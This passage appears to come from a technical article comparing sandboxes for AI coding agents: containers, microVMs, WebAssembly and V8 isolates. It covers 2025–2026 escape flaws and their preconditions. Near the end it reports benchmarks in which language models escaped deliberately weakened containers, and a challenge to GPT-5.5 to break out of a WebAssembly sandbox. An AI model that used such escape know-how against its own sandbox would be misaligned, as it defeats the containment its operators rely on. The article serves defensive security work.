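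Graphics processors (GPUs) are harder to accommodate. Amazon's engineers removed GPU support from the code they started with, and Firecracker's 2020 design could not attach physical devices to a virtual machine. KVM-Agent deliberately omits physical devices because they give the guest another path to the host. The date fix doesn't need a GPU, since the language model runs elsewhere, but a project whose tests need one would require another setup. Nagashima considers a spare physical machine a credible choice where one is available. It gives the agent direct use of the hardware and leaves no host to escape to, but it doesn't protect credentials or the network.

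Sharing files with a sandbox is convenient but reduces protection. KVM-Agent shares no folders, so the user has to export the results and should review them first. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM sandbox for Apple computers, mount the project folder so that the developer and the agent see the same files. Prasakis acknowledges that the agent can read, edit or destroy anything in that folder. None of the five microVM sandboxes he tested alerted programs inside when a file changed on the host. Tools that rebuild a project after every save may depend on such alerts. Since the guest runs Linux, developers also can't test Mac applications there.

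### Why many developers use no sandbox

Most people who go without a sandbox may do so for reasons other than cost and compatibility. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) had a sandbox, 7 had given one up, and 35 had never tried one. The 35 could give several reasons: 21 had never considered a sandbox, 11 knew of no good option, and 9 thought the security benefit was not worth the effort.

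The 33 current and former sandbox users complained more about inconvenience than about speed. Eight had trouble with networking, 8 had to set up their tools from scratch, and 7 found file sharing hard or slow. Only 4 said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine, even though Docker Sandboxes and full virtual machines were the most common choices among current users.

Prasakis warns that his survey was informal and its results anecdotal, and he does not generalize them to all developers. He recruited through his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and online groups at his university, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He therefore expects the true share of sandbox users to be well below 38%.

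Prasakis then turned the complaints into 23 tests of whether a sandbox has a particular feature, such as copying a file in or keeping installed packages after a restart. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM, three open-source rivals, each passed 12. Prasakis built SideKernel, designed the tests and did the scoring, and he acknowledges the bias. The tests also don't measure how hard each sandbox is to escape. SideKernel's code has had no formal security review, so its claim to protect the host rests on the general argument for a separate kernel.

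## The case for WebAssembly and code that starts with no access

Containers and virtual machines give the agent's code a whole Linux system and then limit the harm it can do there. Supporters of WebAssembly prefer to start the code with no access. By itself, a WebAssembly program can only calculate and use its own block of memory. It has no instruction for opening a file, contacting a server or starting another program. It can do these things only by calling functions the host provides, and code such as a date parser needs none of those functions.

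### Checks before and during a run

Developers rarely write WebAssembly by hand. A compiler turns source code in C, Rust or another language into a module, a file that holds the program's instructions, its starting data and the amount of memory it needs. The runtime validates the module before running it, checking that each instruction receives values of the right type and that each call names a function that exists. Control flow must also be structured, according to W3C's *Overview* (2021), part of the official standard. Blocks, loops and conditions nest inside one another, and a branch can lead only to one of the constructs around it. The runtime won't start a module that breaks these rules, so the payment company doesn't have to trust the compiler that produced it.

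The rules block a classic attack. When one function calls another, an ordinary program saves a return address, which marks where the first function should continue. C programs commonly keep this address in the same memory as their data, so an attacker who gets one to write too much text into a variable can overwrite the address and redirect the program. In WebAssembly, only the runtime can reach the memory that holds return addresses, according to Wasmtime's *Security*. (Wasmtime is a widely used runtime for WebAssembly outside the browser.) The program also cannot change its compiled instructions, according to WebAssembly's *Security*, so an attacker cannot add new ones.

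Some programs choose which function to call while they run, for example to use a different date parser for each country. In WebAssembly, the program picks the function by its number in a table, and the runtime checks that the function takes and returns the types the caller expects. A mismatch causes a trap, which stops the program at once. The program cannot handle the trap itself, but the host can catch it and report an error.

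### One block of memory

The program keeps most of its data in a linear memory, which is an array of bytes numbered from zero. The memory grows in pages of 65,536 bytes. Each load or store uses an index that the program calculates, plus a fixed offset that the compiler wrote into the instruction, as WAT Docs' *Execution Model* describes. The runtime must allow the access only if

index + offset + access size ≤ memory size

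Suppose a module with one page of memory, or 65,536 bytes, tries to load 4 bytes at index 65,534 with an offset of 0. The index, offset and load size add up to 65,538, which is more than the size of the memory, so the load traps. With the same offset, the highest index that works for a 4-byte load is 65,532.

The standard also requires the exact sum of the index and offset, so it cannot wrap around. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest possible index, 4,294,967,295, plus an offset of 17 would wrap around to 16, which would look like a valid address.

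A runtime could enforce the rule by adding a check before every access. In SpiderMonkey, Firefox's engine, the check loads the memory's size, compares the address with it and jumps to the access if the address is in range. This slows each access and makes the program larger. The SpiderMonkey team's *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025) explains how browsers avoid most of these checks.

A 32-bit index can refer to only about 4 billion bytes, or 4 GB. When a module requests one page of memory, the browser reserves 4 GB of addresses but makes only the first 65,536 bytes usable. The rest takes up no physical memory. Any index the program can produce falls inside the reservation. If an index falls in the unusable part, called a guard region, the processor detects the forbidden access and the engine turns it into a trap. A 64-bit machine typically has enough addresses for 65,536 such reservations.

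An offset can still push an access past the 4 GB, so SpiderMonkey reserves a little over 32 MB more as a guard region and keeps explicit bounds checks for the rare instructions with larger offsets. It also uses explicit checks on devices without enough address space, such as some phones. Wasmtime uses guard regions by default too, and adds a 2 GB region in front of the memory in case a bug in its compiler treats a large index as a negative number.

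The trick fails for 64-bit memories, which Firefox and Chrome have supported since early 2025. A 64-bit index can refer to any address in the process, including the browser's own data, so no reservation is large enough to catch every bad index. The engine has to check accesses explicitly, and SpiderMonkey's developers report that this makes programs run from 10% to more than 100% slower. They recommend 64-bit memories only for programs that need more than 4 GB.

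### Imports and WASI

A module lists the outside functions it needs as imports, and the host supplies them when starting the module. If the host supplies only a function that returns today's date, the module can get the date but can't do anything else outside its own memory.

Most existing programs use files, a clock and perhaps a network, and WASI is a standard set of imports for these. An ordinary Linux process inherits the permissions of the user who started it, but a WASI program inherits none, which WASI's *Security* describes as having "no ambient authority". The host grants access by passing the program a handle to a particular resource. WASI's developers call these handles capabilities, but they have little in common with the Linux capabilities that Docker removes.

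If the payment company compiled its date parser for WASI, a developer could run it with Wasmtime in either of these ways:

```bash
# No files and no network
wasmtime run parse-date.wasm

# The same, with access to one folder
wasmtime run --dir ./formats parse-date.wasm
```

With the second command, Wasmtime opens the `formats` folder and gives the parser a handle to it. The parser can open files through that handle, but WASI has no function that would give it a handle to the developer's home folder. If the parser tries to read the access keys there, it gets an error.

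This describes WASI 0.1, the oldest version and still the most widely supported. In version 0.2, files, network, clocks and random numbers are separate imports, and anyone can read the list of imports from the compiled program without running it. If an update to the date package added a network import, an automated check could flag it before the update ran.

The standard is still changing. WASI 0.3.0, released on June 11, 2026, lets programs built from several parts wait for slow operations, such as network replies, without the parts blocking one another. Bytecode Alliance's *WASI 0.3* describes it as a stable release. The Alliance also maintains Wasmtime. Wasmtime 45 could run the release candidate, and the Alliance promised full support by default in version 46. The tools that compile Python, JavaScript, Go and other languages for 0.3 were still in progress at the release. Rust Project's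 *Wasm Components* makes better support a goal for 2026. The underlying specification, which defines how the parts of a program fit together, has not reached version 1.0, which Bytecode Alliance's *The road to Component Model 1.0* calls the next big milestone.

A runtime can support WASI without being a sandbox. Node.js, the most common way to run JavaScript on servers, offers WASI, but according to its documentation, programs can escape its file restrictions. A company that follows the same steps with Node.js as with Wasmtime gets a much weaker guarantee.

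### Limits on instructions and memory

A program with no access to anything can still loop forever or fill the host's memory. Wasmtime lets the host cap the memory and give the module an allowance of "fuel". Instructions use up fuel as they run, and the module traps when none is left.

Choosing the fuel allowance is difficult. Willison (2026) uses a default of 20 million units in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* but says he is not confident in the number. The suggested limits for model-written code in LLM WASM Sandbox, a small open-source package that runs the standard version of Python, are 500 million units and 32 MB of memory. Yet a sample warning in its documentation recommends 15 billion units for a script that only loads a spreadsheet library and creates an empty workbook. Fuel covers only the module's own instructions, so a host that supplies a slow function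 has to limit that function separately.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The bounds rule protects the host, but a program can still corrupt its own memory. The runtime checks each access against the size of the whole memory, not the size of the intended variable. Suppose the company compiles an old date library written in C and uses one instance of it for many payments. An overlong date could overwrite the next payment's data without causing a trap, because the write stays within the memory. An attacker could also overwrite a stored function number and make the program call a different function of the same type. The company could limit the damage to one payment by starting a new instance, with a new memory, for each.

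A program can also misuse a function it has been given. With write access to a folder, it can delete everything inside. For the shopkeepers' reports, the host might supply a function that takes a shop's number and returns its sales, but a generated program could pass in another shop's number. A safer function takes no number and always returns the sales of the shopkeeper who asked. An article published by USENIX, an association for computer systems research, warns that any function exposed to sandboxed code needs this kind of care.

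Printed text can do harm because some terminals treat certain character sequences as commands, which can write files or insert text as if the user had typed it. Wasmtime replaces these sequences with harmless ones when a program prints to a terminal.

As with any sandbox, none of these checks would catch a wrong date.

These protections also depend on the runtime, and Wasmtime had security flaws in 2026. Researchers have built WebAssembly compilers with machine-checked proofs of isolation to reduce that risk, but timing attacks such as Spectre can still reveal data without breaking the bounds rule.

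### Plug-ins and generated Python

WebAssembly is well suited to plug-ins, which are add-ons that usually run with all the privileges of the application they extend. A faulty plug-in can therefore break the application or leak its data. WASI's *Introduction* argues that every project with plug-ins should use WASI. Mozilla already uses WebAssembly in Firefox to confine some of the browser's own libraries, including ones that render fonts and parse XML, a text format for data. Like the date parser, those libraries take untrusted input, do a calculation and return a result.

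Model-written code is often Python, which needs an interpreter, a program that reads and runs the code. Developers compile the interpreter to WebAssembly and load each generated script into its memory as data. The script can then do only what the interpreter can do.

Pyodide is a WebAssembly version of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* shows how a web application can use it to draw charts. A model writes a Python script for the chart, and the application sends the script to the user's browser instead of running it on the server. The script runs inside the browser's sandbox, which separates malicious code from the server and from other users. The application's operator also pays for less computing.

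On a server, Pyodide is much riskier. Pydantic, a company that makes Python tools, used it in mcp-run-python, which ran agents' scripts with Pyodide inside a JavaScript runtime called Deno. Pydantic has retired the project because it found "no safe way" to do this while keeping delays reasonable. Python code in Pyodide can run any JavaScript, so it can do whatever the runtime can do, such as read the runtime's files or alter how later scripts run. Pydantic says that Pyodide and Deno are both behaving as advertised. WebAssembly's memory guarantee held, but the interpreter had an import that gave it very broad access to JavaScript. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* reported on seven products that had relied on Pyodide as a sandbox.

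NVIDIA's browser design allows the same access, but the damage is smaller. Unless the developer isolates it from the rest of the page, a malicious chart script could do what the page's own JavaScript can do, which may include acting on that site as the logged-in user.

Simon Willison, who develops the open-source data tool Datasette, chose a narrower interpreter, MicroPython, which is a small version of Python for microcontrollers. His sandbox, released in June 2026, runs it in Wasmtime, and the compiled interpreter takes up 362 KB. He wanted a sandbox that users could install like any other Python package, and that limited memory and processor time and controlled access to files, the network and host functions. He ruled out JavaScript engines as too complicated and too hard to embed.

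A script in this sandbox can call only the host functions that the application exposes. OpenAI's Codex wrote the 78 lines of C that connect scripts to those functions. MicroPython normally stops at the end of each script and loses its variables, so Willison's version keeps it running in a loop that fetches the next piece of code from the host. An agent can then load data in one step and analyse it in the next.

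Willison says he is not a C programmer, but argues that a fatal flaw in the C code could at worst make the run fail with an error. This is slightly too optimistic, since a flaw could also corrupt the interpreter's data and silently change a result. But it could not give a script a function that the host never supplied. Willison already uses the sandbox in a plug-in for Datasette's AI agent. He also challenged GPT-5.5 to break out of it, and the model had not succeeded by the time he wrote. He still labels the sandbox an alpha release and recommends it only to people willing to take a significant risk.

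Pydantic replaced its retired project with Monty, a new interpreter for a small part of Python. Monty has no access to files, settings or the network except through functions that the developer provides, and Pydantic says it starts in a few microseconds. Monty doesn't need WebAssembly, but *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026) describes compiling it to WebAssembly anyway, to put one sandbox inside another. In February 2026, Monty could not run scripts that define classes. Willison expects this to matter little, because a model that gets an error message can rewrite its script. That works for a new ten-line program but doesn't help with a repository that already contains thousands of classes.

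### Cloudflare's isolates

Cloudflare, which runs customers' code in data centres around the world, offers a different kind of sandbox that also starts with little access. Its Dynamic Workers, in open beta since March 2026, run each piece of generated JavaScript in an isolate, a separate instance of V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Varda, Pai and Gupta say that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, which they say is about 100 times faster than a typical container, with 10 to 100 times less memory. Their announcement gives no measurements to support these figures.

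The application controls what the generated code can use. In Cloudflare's example, it passes in an object with functions for reading and posting messages in one chat room, and a single setting blocks internet access. Varda and colleagues argue that a few purpose-built functions are easier to secure than a filter on web requests, because a filter has to account for every header and parameter that could change what a request does. If the code needs the web, the application can inspect each request and add any credentials before it leaves.

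An isolate that runs JavaScript depends for its separation on V8, a large and complicated engine, rather than on WebAssembly's simple bounds rule. Generated code also often runs on the same thread as the application that loaded it. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. As further defences, Cloudflare installs V8's security fixes within hours, puts a second sandbox around the engine, keeps riskier customers apart and scans code for malicious patterns. A company that simply runs V8 on its own server gets the quick start without these defences.

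Zite's customers build business applications by chatting with a model. Zite runs each automation in its own Dynamic Worker, with access only to the services it needs, and handles millions of runs a day. This is good evidence that such a design is fast and practical enough for something like the shopkeepers' reports, though it doesn't measure how well the isolates resist attack.

### What a repository needs

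Testing a change to a repository is harder than running a short script. To test the date fix, the agent runs a package manager, a compiler, the build script and a test runner, and the tests may need a database. These are separate programs, and several of them start others.

Ordinary WebAssembly runtimes have no equivalent of the Linux calls that start a new process. panel-live, a tool based on Pyodide, doesn't support subprocesses or threads and has a memory limit of 2 GB, according to its *Known Limitations*. Cloudflare's *Standard Library* notes that Python programs on its platform, which also uses Pyodide, can import the modules for threads and multiple processes, but that these modules don't work. According to PyMode's *Limitations*, CPython compiled for WASI has similar gaps and also lacks Python's standard network module. A test suite that starts a web server and a database in the background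 would therefore fail in any of these environments, even if the change was correct.

Another obstacle is that many Python packages contain parts written in C or Rust, which someone has to compile for WebAssembly. Pyodide's maintainers used to do this for more than 300 packages. Since *PEP 783*, a packaging standard, was accepted, package authors can publish WebAssembly builds on PyPI, Python's main package registry. Willison's *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide* (2026) counted 28 packages with such builds by mid-June, about two months after PyPI began accepting them. The payment company's new date package will probably work if it is pure Python, but it needs a WebAssembly build if it wraps a C library.

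Several developers have tried to run existing Linux software in WebAssembly without changing it. container2wasm converts a container image into a module that includes an emulator, a program that imitates a processor. The container's programs run on the emulated processor, so they can start other programs as usual, and the module runs in Wasmtime or a browser. Emulation slows every instruction, which is a serious drawback for a compiler. Its developers still call container2wasm experimental. elfconv instead translates compiled Linux programs into WebAssembly. Version 1.0.0 imitates starting new processes in the browser well enough to run the Bash command line, but elfconv has to recreate Linux's system calls one by one, as gVisor does.

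Docker has deprecated the Docker Desktop feature that runs WebAssembly modules alongside containers. Docker's *Wasm workloads* says the feature is no longer maintained and will be removed in a future release.

### Which parts of a change fit

How well a piece of work suits WebAssembly depends mainly on how much of an operating system it needs. The payment company's work would divide roughly like this:

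| Work | Suitable for WebAssembly? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning typed text into a date | Yes | Needs only the text |
| Reading regional formats from a file | Yes | Needs one folder |
| A shopkeeper's custom report | Yes | Needs one function that returns that shop's sales |
| Tests of the parser alone | Often | The test runner must work in a single process |
| A date package with C code | Sometimes | Someone must have compiled it for WebAssembly |
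| Installing packages and running the build script | No | These start other programs |
| Tests of the whole service with its database | No | They need several programs and a network |

Tests in WebAssembly can also give misleading results if the service uses a different interpreter in production. MicroPython includes only a small part of Python's standard library, and even Pyodide passes most but not all of CPython's tests. A date function could work in the sandbox and fail in the service, or the reverse.

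The company could avoid this by using both kinds of sandbox. The agent would build and test the whole change in a container or a microVM, where the compiler and database work normally. The build would compile the parser to WebAssembly, and the payment service would run that same module in production, so the parser and its package would stay confined after the merge.

This takes some design work, because someone has to separate the parser from the rest of the service and define what passes between them. For a date parser, that interface is one short function. A change to the code that records payments would be a poor candidate, because that code has to write to the database, and a sandbox that allowed this would also allow it to write the wrong amount.

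## How often isolation fails, and what is exposed when it does

A container depends on the host's kernel and on the tool that sets the container up. A microVM depends on its virtual machine monitor and on KVM, and a WebAssembly module depends on the runtime that compiles and runs it. Between November 2025 and July 2026, researchers and developers published serious flaws in all of these components. The number of flaws matters less to the payment company than what an attacker needed to exploit them and what the attacker could reach afterwards.

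### Three flaws in runc

Docker, Podman and Kubernetes by default create containers with a program called runc. On 5 November 2025 its maintainers released fixes for three flaws, CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, traces all three to one weakness. Linux presents some kernel settings as special files, and runc has to stop the container from writing to them. An attacker who interfered while runc was setting up the container could get around that protection and take over the host, even if the kernel itself had no bug.

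To exploit these flaws, an attacker needed some control over how the container started, through a malicious image or unusual mount settings. A date package running in a container that the company had configured could not have exploited them. But a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building an image, can also include mount settings. An agent that edits the project's Dockerfile and builds the image could therefore have triggered the flaws, as could a CI system that builds images from pull requests. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, was most concerned about shared systems where users define their own containers, and rated the risk much lower for companies that run only vetted images.

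Some of the hardening described earlier would have helped. Running as an ordinary user, or mapping the container's root to an unprivileged host account, blocks CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565. Against CVE-2025-52881, Sarai recommends rootless containers, because runc then lacks the privileges to do most of the damage. AppArmor and SELinux, Docker's extra layer of protection, can't stop the full version of that attack, which can also disable their rules for the container.

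Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 of runc include the fix, which took more than 20 patches. Two other container runtimes, youki and crun, had similar flaws. The developers of LXC, an older container system, consider containers without user mapping fundamentally insecure, so they don't count escapes from them as security flaws.

### Copy Fail

Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, to avoid rereading them from disk. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a kernel bug that lets an ordinary user overwrite four bytes at a time in the cached copy of any file they can read. The file on disk stays the same, but every program that opens it gets the altered version until the kernel drops the copy from memory. The user can become root by altering a program that runs as root. The bug dates from a 2017 optimization. Its finders published it on 29 April 2026 with a working 732-byte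 exploit.

Linux has no namespace for the page cache, so all the containers on a host share it. Im (2026) explains in *Copy Fail* that containers built from the same base image usually share that image's files on the host, and therefore the cached copies too. If the company's tests and another customer's service both start from the standard Python image, a hostile date package could alter a Python file that the other service loads, without leaving its own container. Im, whose team found the bug, also demonstrated a route from an ordinary container to root on a Kubernetes host.

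The attacker needed little more than the ability to run code in a container with default settings. Docker's default profiles, including its seccomp filter, allowed the kind of socket that the exploit uses. Docker released two fixes (Docker, 2026). The first blocked the socket with seccomp, but an older system call can open the same socket, and seccomp can't read that call's arguments. Docker therefore blocked the older call entirely, which cut off the network for many 32-bit programs. The second fix, in version 29.4.3, restored the call and moved the block into the AppArmor and SELinux rules, which act when the kernel creates the socket. On a host that uses neither system, the older call can still open the socket. Amazon's engineers gave the same trade-off between security and compatibility as a reason for building Firecracker.

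Daytona rents out sandboxes, several of which can share a host. Its *Security Update* (2026) reports that before the company fixed its hosts, code in one sandbox could alter cached files visible to other customers on the same machine. The company's tests did not produce an escape to the host, and its logs showed no sign of an attack. Daytona protected every host within 12 hours and refused new sign-ups until it had finished, so that nobody could open an account to exploit the bug.

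Developers' machines were vulnerable too. NewMaxx (2026) notes in *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), Public PoC for Linux Kernel LPE Across Mainstream Distros* that the unmodified exploit worked in WSL2, which is where Claude Code's sandbox runs on Windows. By 4 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed Copy Fail among the flaws attackers were known to be using.

### The rootless test

An engineer who works on the CI machines of GNOME, a Linux desktop project, tried the public exploit in a copy of the rootless container setup on a vulnerable kernel (dragonsreach.it, *CVE-2026-31431*, 2026). The exploit altered the cached program and made an ordinary user root inside the container. On the host, that "root" was still an unprivileged account, so it could not change system files or touch other users' processes. The engineer concluded that the design had contained the attack.

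A day later the engineer added that the write to the page cache had worked, so other containers started from the same image could run the altered program. Rootless mode had protected the host from this exploit but not the neighbouring containers. The engineer still thought rootless mode made an attack much harder, since the attacker would have to know which images the neighbours used and which programs they ran.

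The test also covered only the exploit that was public at the time, and Im described the route to the host two weeks later. GNOME's engineers were already considering running each job in a new microVM.

### What a second kernel changes

The kernel inside a virtual machine may also contain Copy Fail, which would let a hostile package become root there and alter any file in that machine's page cache. But the host and every other virtual machine keep their own page caches in separate memory, so the package would need another flaw, in the virtual machine monitor or KVM, to escape.

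*E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (Srnka, 2026) gives this explanation for E2B, which rents out Firecracker sandboxes. E2B had also left the faulty module out of its guest kernels because agents don't need it. Srnka has a product to sell, but Im reaches the same conclusion about Kata Containers and about Fargate, an Amazon service that can run each Kubernetes pod in its own microVM. Amazon still planned to patch Fargate in mid-May, according to AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026). The patch also matters inside a microVM. If an agent's microVM also runs the project's test database in a container, the two share a guest kernel, and Copy Fail works between them.

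Im lists gVisor as effective too, because its user-space kernel, the Sentry, doesn't share the host's page cache. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) made the argument before Copy Fail, using an earlier Linux flaw that containers could reach with Docker's default privileges. gVisor had never implemented the faulty feature, and even a similar bug in the Sentry would not have given an attacker control of the host's kernel.

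Google Cloud reports in a bulletin for its Kubernetes service that CVE-2026-23111, a more recent kernel flaw, affected standard clusters but not those using GKE Sandbox, its version of gVisor. Google developed gVisor, so it has some interest in the comparison, but it also concedes that its own standard product was vulnerable.

### Flaws in microVMs

Virtual machines had serious flaws in 2026 as well, though most of them required more from the attacker than Copy Fail did.

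| Flaw | Faulty part | What the attacker needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1386 (January) | Firecracker's jailer | Access to the jailer's folder on the host | Firecracker 1.13.2 or 1.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-5747 (April) | An optional way for Firecracker to connect virtual devices | Root in the guest, the option switched on, and further conditions | Firecracker 1.14.4 or 1.15.1 |
| CVE-2026-53359, "Januscape" (July) | KVM on Intel and AMD processors | Root in a guest that can use nested virtualization | New host kernel, or nested virtualization off |
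| CVE-2026-44210 (July) | Kata's file-sharing helper | Permission to create pods | Kata 3.31.0 |

CVE-2026-1386, the flaw in Firecracker's jailer, could under certain circumstances let a user overwrite any file on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) states that Amazon's own services were safe because they restrict access to the host and to the jailer's folder. A company that runs Firecracker itself has to set those permissions.

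CVE-2026-5747 allowed a root user in the guest to crash Firecracker and possibly run code on the host. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), running code also required something like a custom guest kernel or a particular snapshot configuration, and no Amazon service was affected. Other providers may not have been as safe, since snapshots and custom kernels are common ways to make sandboxes start quickly. Turning off the faulty option can also slow disk and network traffic.

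Januscape is more worrying because it is a KVM flaw and so bypasses the jailer. The bug had been in Linux for 16 years. The public exploit only crashes the host, but *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*, from the virtual machine management software maker VirtFusion, mentions a private version that the researcher says runs code there as root. VirtFusion groups the bug with two other KVM escapes from 2026, one of which, ITScape, affects only Arm processors. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* on Januscape reported no known attacks.

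Januscape can be exploited only where nested virtualization is enabled, and Firecracker and Kata need that feature to run microVMs on ordinary cloud servers. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, warns that on an unpatched cloud that offers it, one customer could compromise another's virtual machine or the host. A company with its own physical servers can turn the feature off, since building and testing a date parser doesn't require a virtual machine inside the sandbox.

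The Kata flaw required no kernel bug. According to GCVE (2026), a database of security flaws, Kata's default settings let anyone who could create a pod change the options of the program that shares files with the guest, and so make it share the host's files. An agent could do this only if it had permission to create pods, not just to run code in an existing one.

gVisor has a shorter record. In June 2026, the newest entry in releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor CVE History* was a flaw from the previous year. OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) attributes it to mistakes in handling file permissions, which let unprivileged users open restricted files. The short list could mean that gVisor has few flaws or that fewer people have looked for them.

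### Wasmtime's twelve advisories

Wasmtime compiles each module into machine code that must keep the module inside its own memory. A compiler mistake can therefore let a valid module read or change the host program's memory. On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's developers published 12 security advisories. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) explains that the team found 11 of the flaws in a three-week search with language models. A user found the other in ordinary use. Two of the 11 were critical because a malicious module could use them to escape the sandbox.

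Wasmtime has two main compilers, Cranelift and the newer Winch. One critical flaw was in Winch. The other was in Cranelift, but only when it produced code for 64-bit Arm processors. Cranelift is the default, so anyone running Wasmtime with default settings on an ordinary Intel or AMD machine avoided both flaws. That was partly because most production systems have used this combination, so the developers have examined it most closely. Nobody was continuously fuzzing either compiler on Arm (testing it automatically with huge numbers of generated inputs), because Google's free fuzzing service, on which Wasmtime relies, has no Arm machines. A developer with an Arm laptop could therefore have run the date parser with the same command and had weaker protection.

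The Cranelift flaw is surprising because researchers had formally verified the part of the compiler that contained it. Formal verification means proving mathematically, with software that checks the proof, that code meets a specification. The proof covered a model of the rules Cranelift uses to choose processor instructions. In version 32, the developers changed the rules without updating the model, and the change introduced the flaw. When the team later updated the model, the verification software flagged the same flaw that the language models had found.

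The method worked, but nobody had applied it to the code that users were running. The developers now plan to verify every change to these rules in CI, though the proof would still not cover Winch or the rest of the runtime. Three of the other flaws were in code that passes text between the parts of a program, which the team had tested thoroughly with valid text but never fuzzed with invalid text.

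What an escape exposes depends on where the runtime runs. A module that escapes from Wasmtime gets into the program that started it. If that program is the payment service running the date parser, the escape could expose the keys for moving money. The company could reduce the danger by running the parser's runtime as a separate process without those keys, inside a container or a microVM. One of the low-severity flaws could leak data from one module's instance to another, which is a reason to separate the shopkeepers' reports in the same way.

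### Leaks through the processor

Modern processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces that another program can sometimes measure and use to infer secret data. Spectre is the best-known attack of this kind. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (Weissman, Tiemann and Eisenbarth, 2023) examines the problem in Firecracker. Researchers are still finding new leaks, including two in AMD processors covered by Ubuntu's July 2026 notice, *USN-8595-2*.

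Wasmtime includes some defences against Spectre, and operators can install processor and kernel updates. Running the task on a machine that holds no one else's data is more reliable.

### Why counting flaws is misleading

A shorter list of advisories than Wasmtime's is weak evidence that a sandbox is safer, because few sandboxes have been searched as thoroughly. Wasmtime's developers published three times as many advisories on one day as in all of 2025, and doubled the number of critical ones in the project's history. Many of the flaws were old, and the team found them because it looked harder. Its search found no new security flaws after the second week, which suggests that the tools it used had found most of what they could in the code they examined.

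Money also affects how hard people look for vulnerabilities. Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The bug had survived in heavily used code for 16 years, so a lack of known vulnerabilities is weak evidence that code is secure.

AI now speeds up the search for vulnerabilities. According to copy.fail, the website of the bug's finders, a human researcher had the idea that led to Copy Fail, and an AI tool then searched the kernel's whole cryptographic subsystem in about an hour. Anthropic reported Firecracker's CVE-2026-5747 to Amazon. Attackers can run similar searches without publishing the results.

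Language models can also exploit flaws that are already known. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reported that in March 2026 models escaped from misconfigured containers in a test called SandboxEscapeBench but did not solve its kernel-level tasks. In newer results, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, solved all 18 tasks at least once. The researchers deliberately built a known weakness into every task, so the result shows that a capable agent can escape from a container with an old kernel or a careless setting, but not that it can escape from one that is patched and well configured.

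Developers can now fix flaws quickly too, as the Wasmtime team did, but operators still have to install the fixes. Copy Fail's finders waited a month before publishing and believed that the major Linux distributions had patches ready. Docker found that most did not, and wrote on 27 May that Ubuntu still had no patched kernel. Arges, Zaman and Islam report in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability* that even Cloudflare, which deploys kernel updates every two weeks, was vulnerable on the day of disclosure. The fix had been in the newest version of Linux for a month but had not reached the older version that most of Cloudflare's servers used. Cloudflare blocked the faulty feature across its servers by the following evening, without waiting for new kernels.

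More kernel flaws followed within weeks. According to Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*, Dirty Frag, which also lets ordinary users become root, became public in May before any distribution had a patch, because someone broke the agreement to keep it secret. It was in different kernel modules, so removing the one behind Copy Fail would not have fixed it. Kernel developers are also trying to remove entire sources of such flaws, and the interface behind Copy Fail is now officially deprecated, according to a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026).

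Of the three approaches, shared-kernel containers are the hardest to justify for running strangers' code side by side. Copy Fail needed no unusual settings and reached neighbouring containers through a part of Linux that containers were never designed to separate. The Firecracker flaws and Januscape all had preconditions that a careful operator could remove. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum and put a container inside it. A container remains defensible for a single task on a machine with no secrets and no other workloads.

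### What would settle it

A fair comparison would give the same attackers, both people and current AI models, equal time and money to break each sandbox. Every sandbox would run with its recommended settings and all available patches, and the attackers would have to find flaws that nobody had planted. The comparison would measure the time and money needed to escape, not the number of bugs found. SandboxEscapeBench could be a starting point, but it uses only known flaws and leaves out hypervisor escapes and processor leaks.

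Public rewards could make this test continuous. If companies offered the same $250,000 for an escape from gVisor, Wasmtime or a hardened container, how long each reward went unclaimed would be some evidence of relative strength, provided enough skilled people tried for each.

Sandbox providers could fill gaps in the laboratory evidence by reporting how many escapes they detect per million tasks, how many other customers each escape exposed, and how long their last unpatched host stayed in service after a flaw became public. Daytona's account of its 12 hours is a rare example. If many providers reported these figures, a company could weigh the chance of an escape against what its own hosts contain.

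## The case for controlling the network first, and how well allowlists hold

Even a flawless microVM leaves the network open unless someone restricts it. Some engineers therefore prioritize limits on network access, where the agent may write, and secrets over the choice between a container, a virtual machine and WebAssembly.

NVIDIA's red team set out a version of this view in January 2026. It treats three controls as mandatory and recommends six others, including a separate kernel.

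| Control | Status | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit outgoing connections | Mandatory | Theft of data, and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the project folder | Mandatory | Planting code in files that run automatically, such as a shell's start-up file |
| Block writes to configuration files anywhere | Mandatory | Altering commands that the agent's software runs outside the sandbox |
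| Block reads outside the project folder | Recommended | Theft of keys and exploration of the machine |
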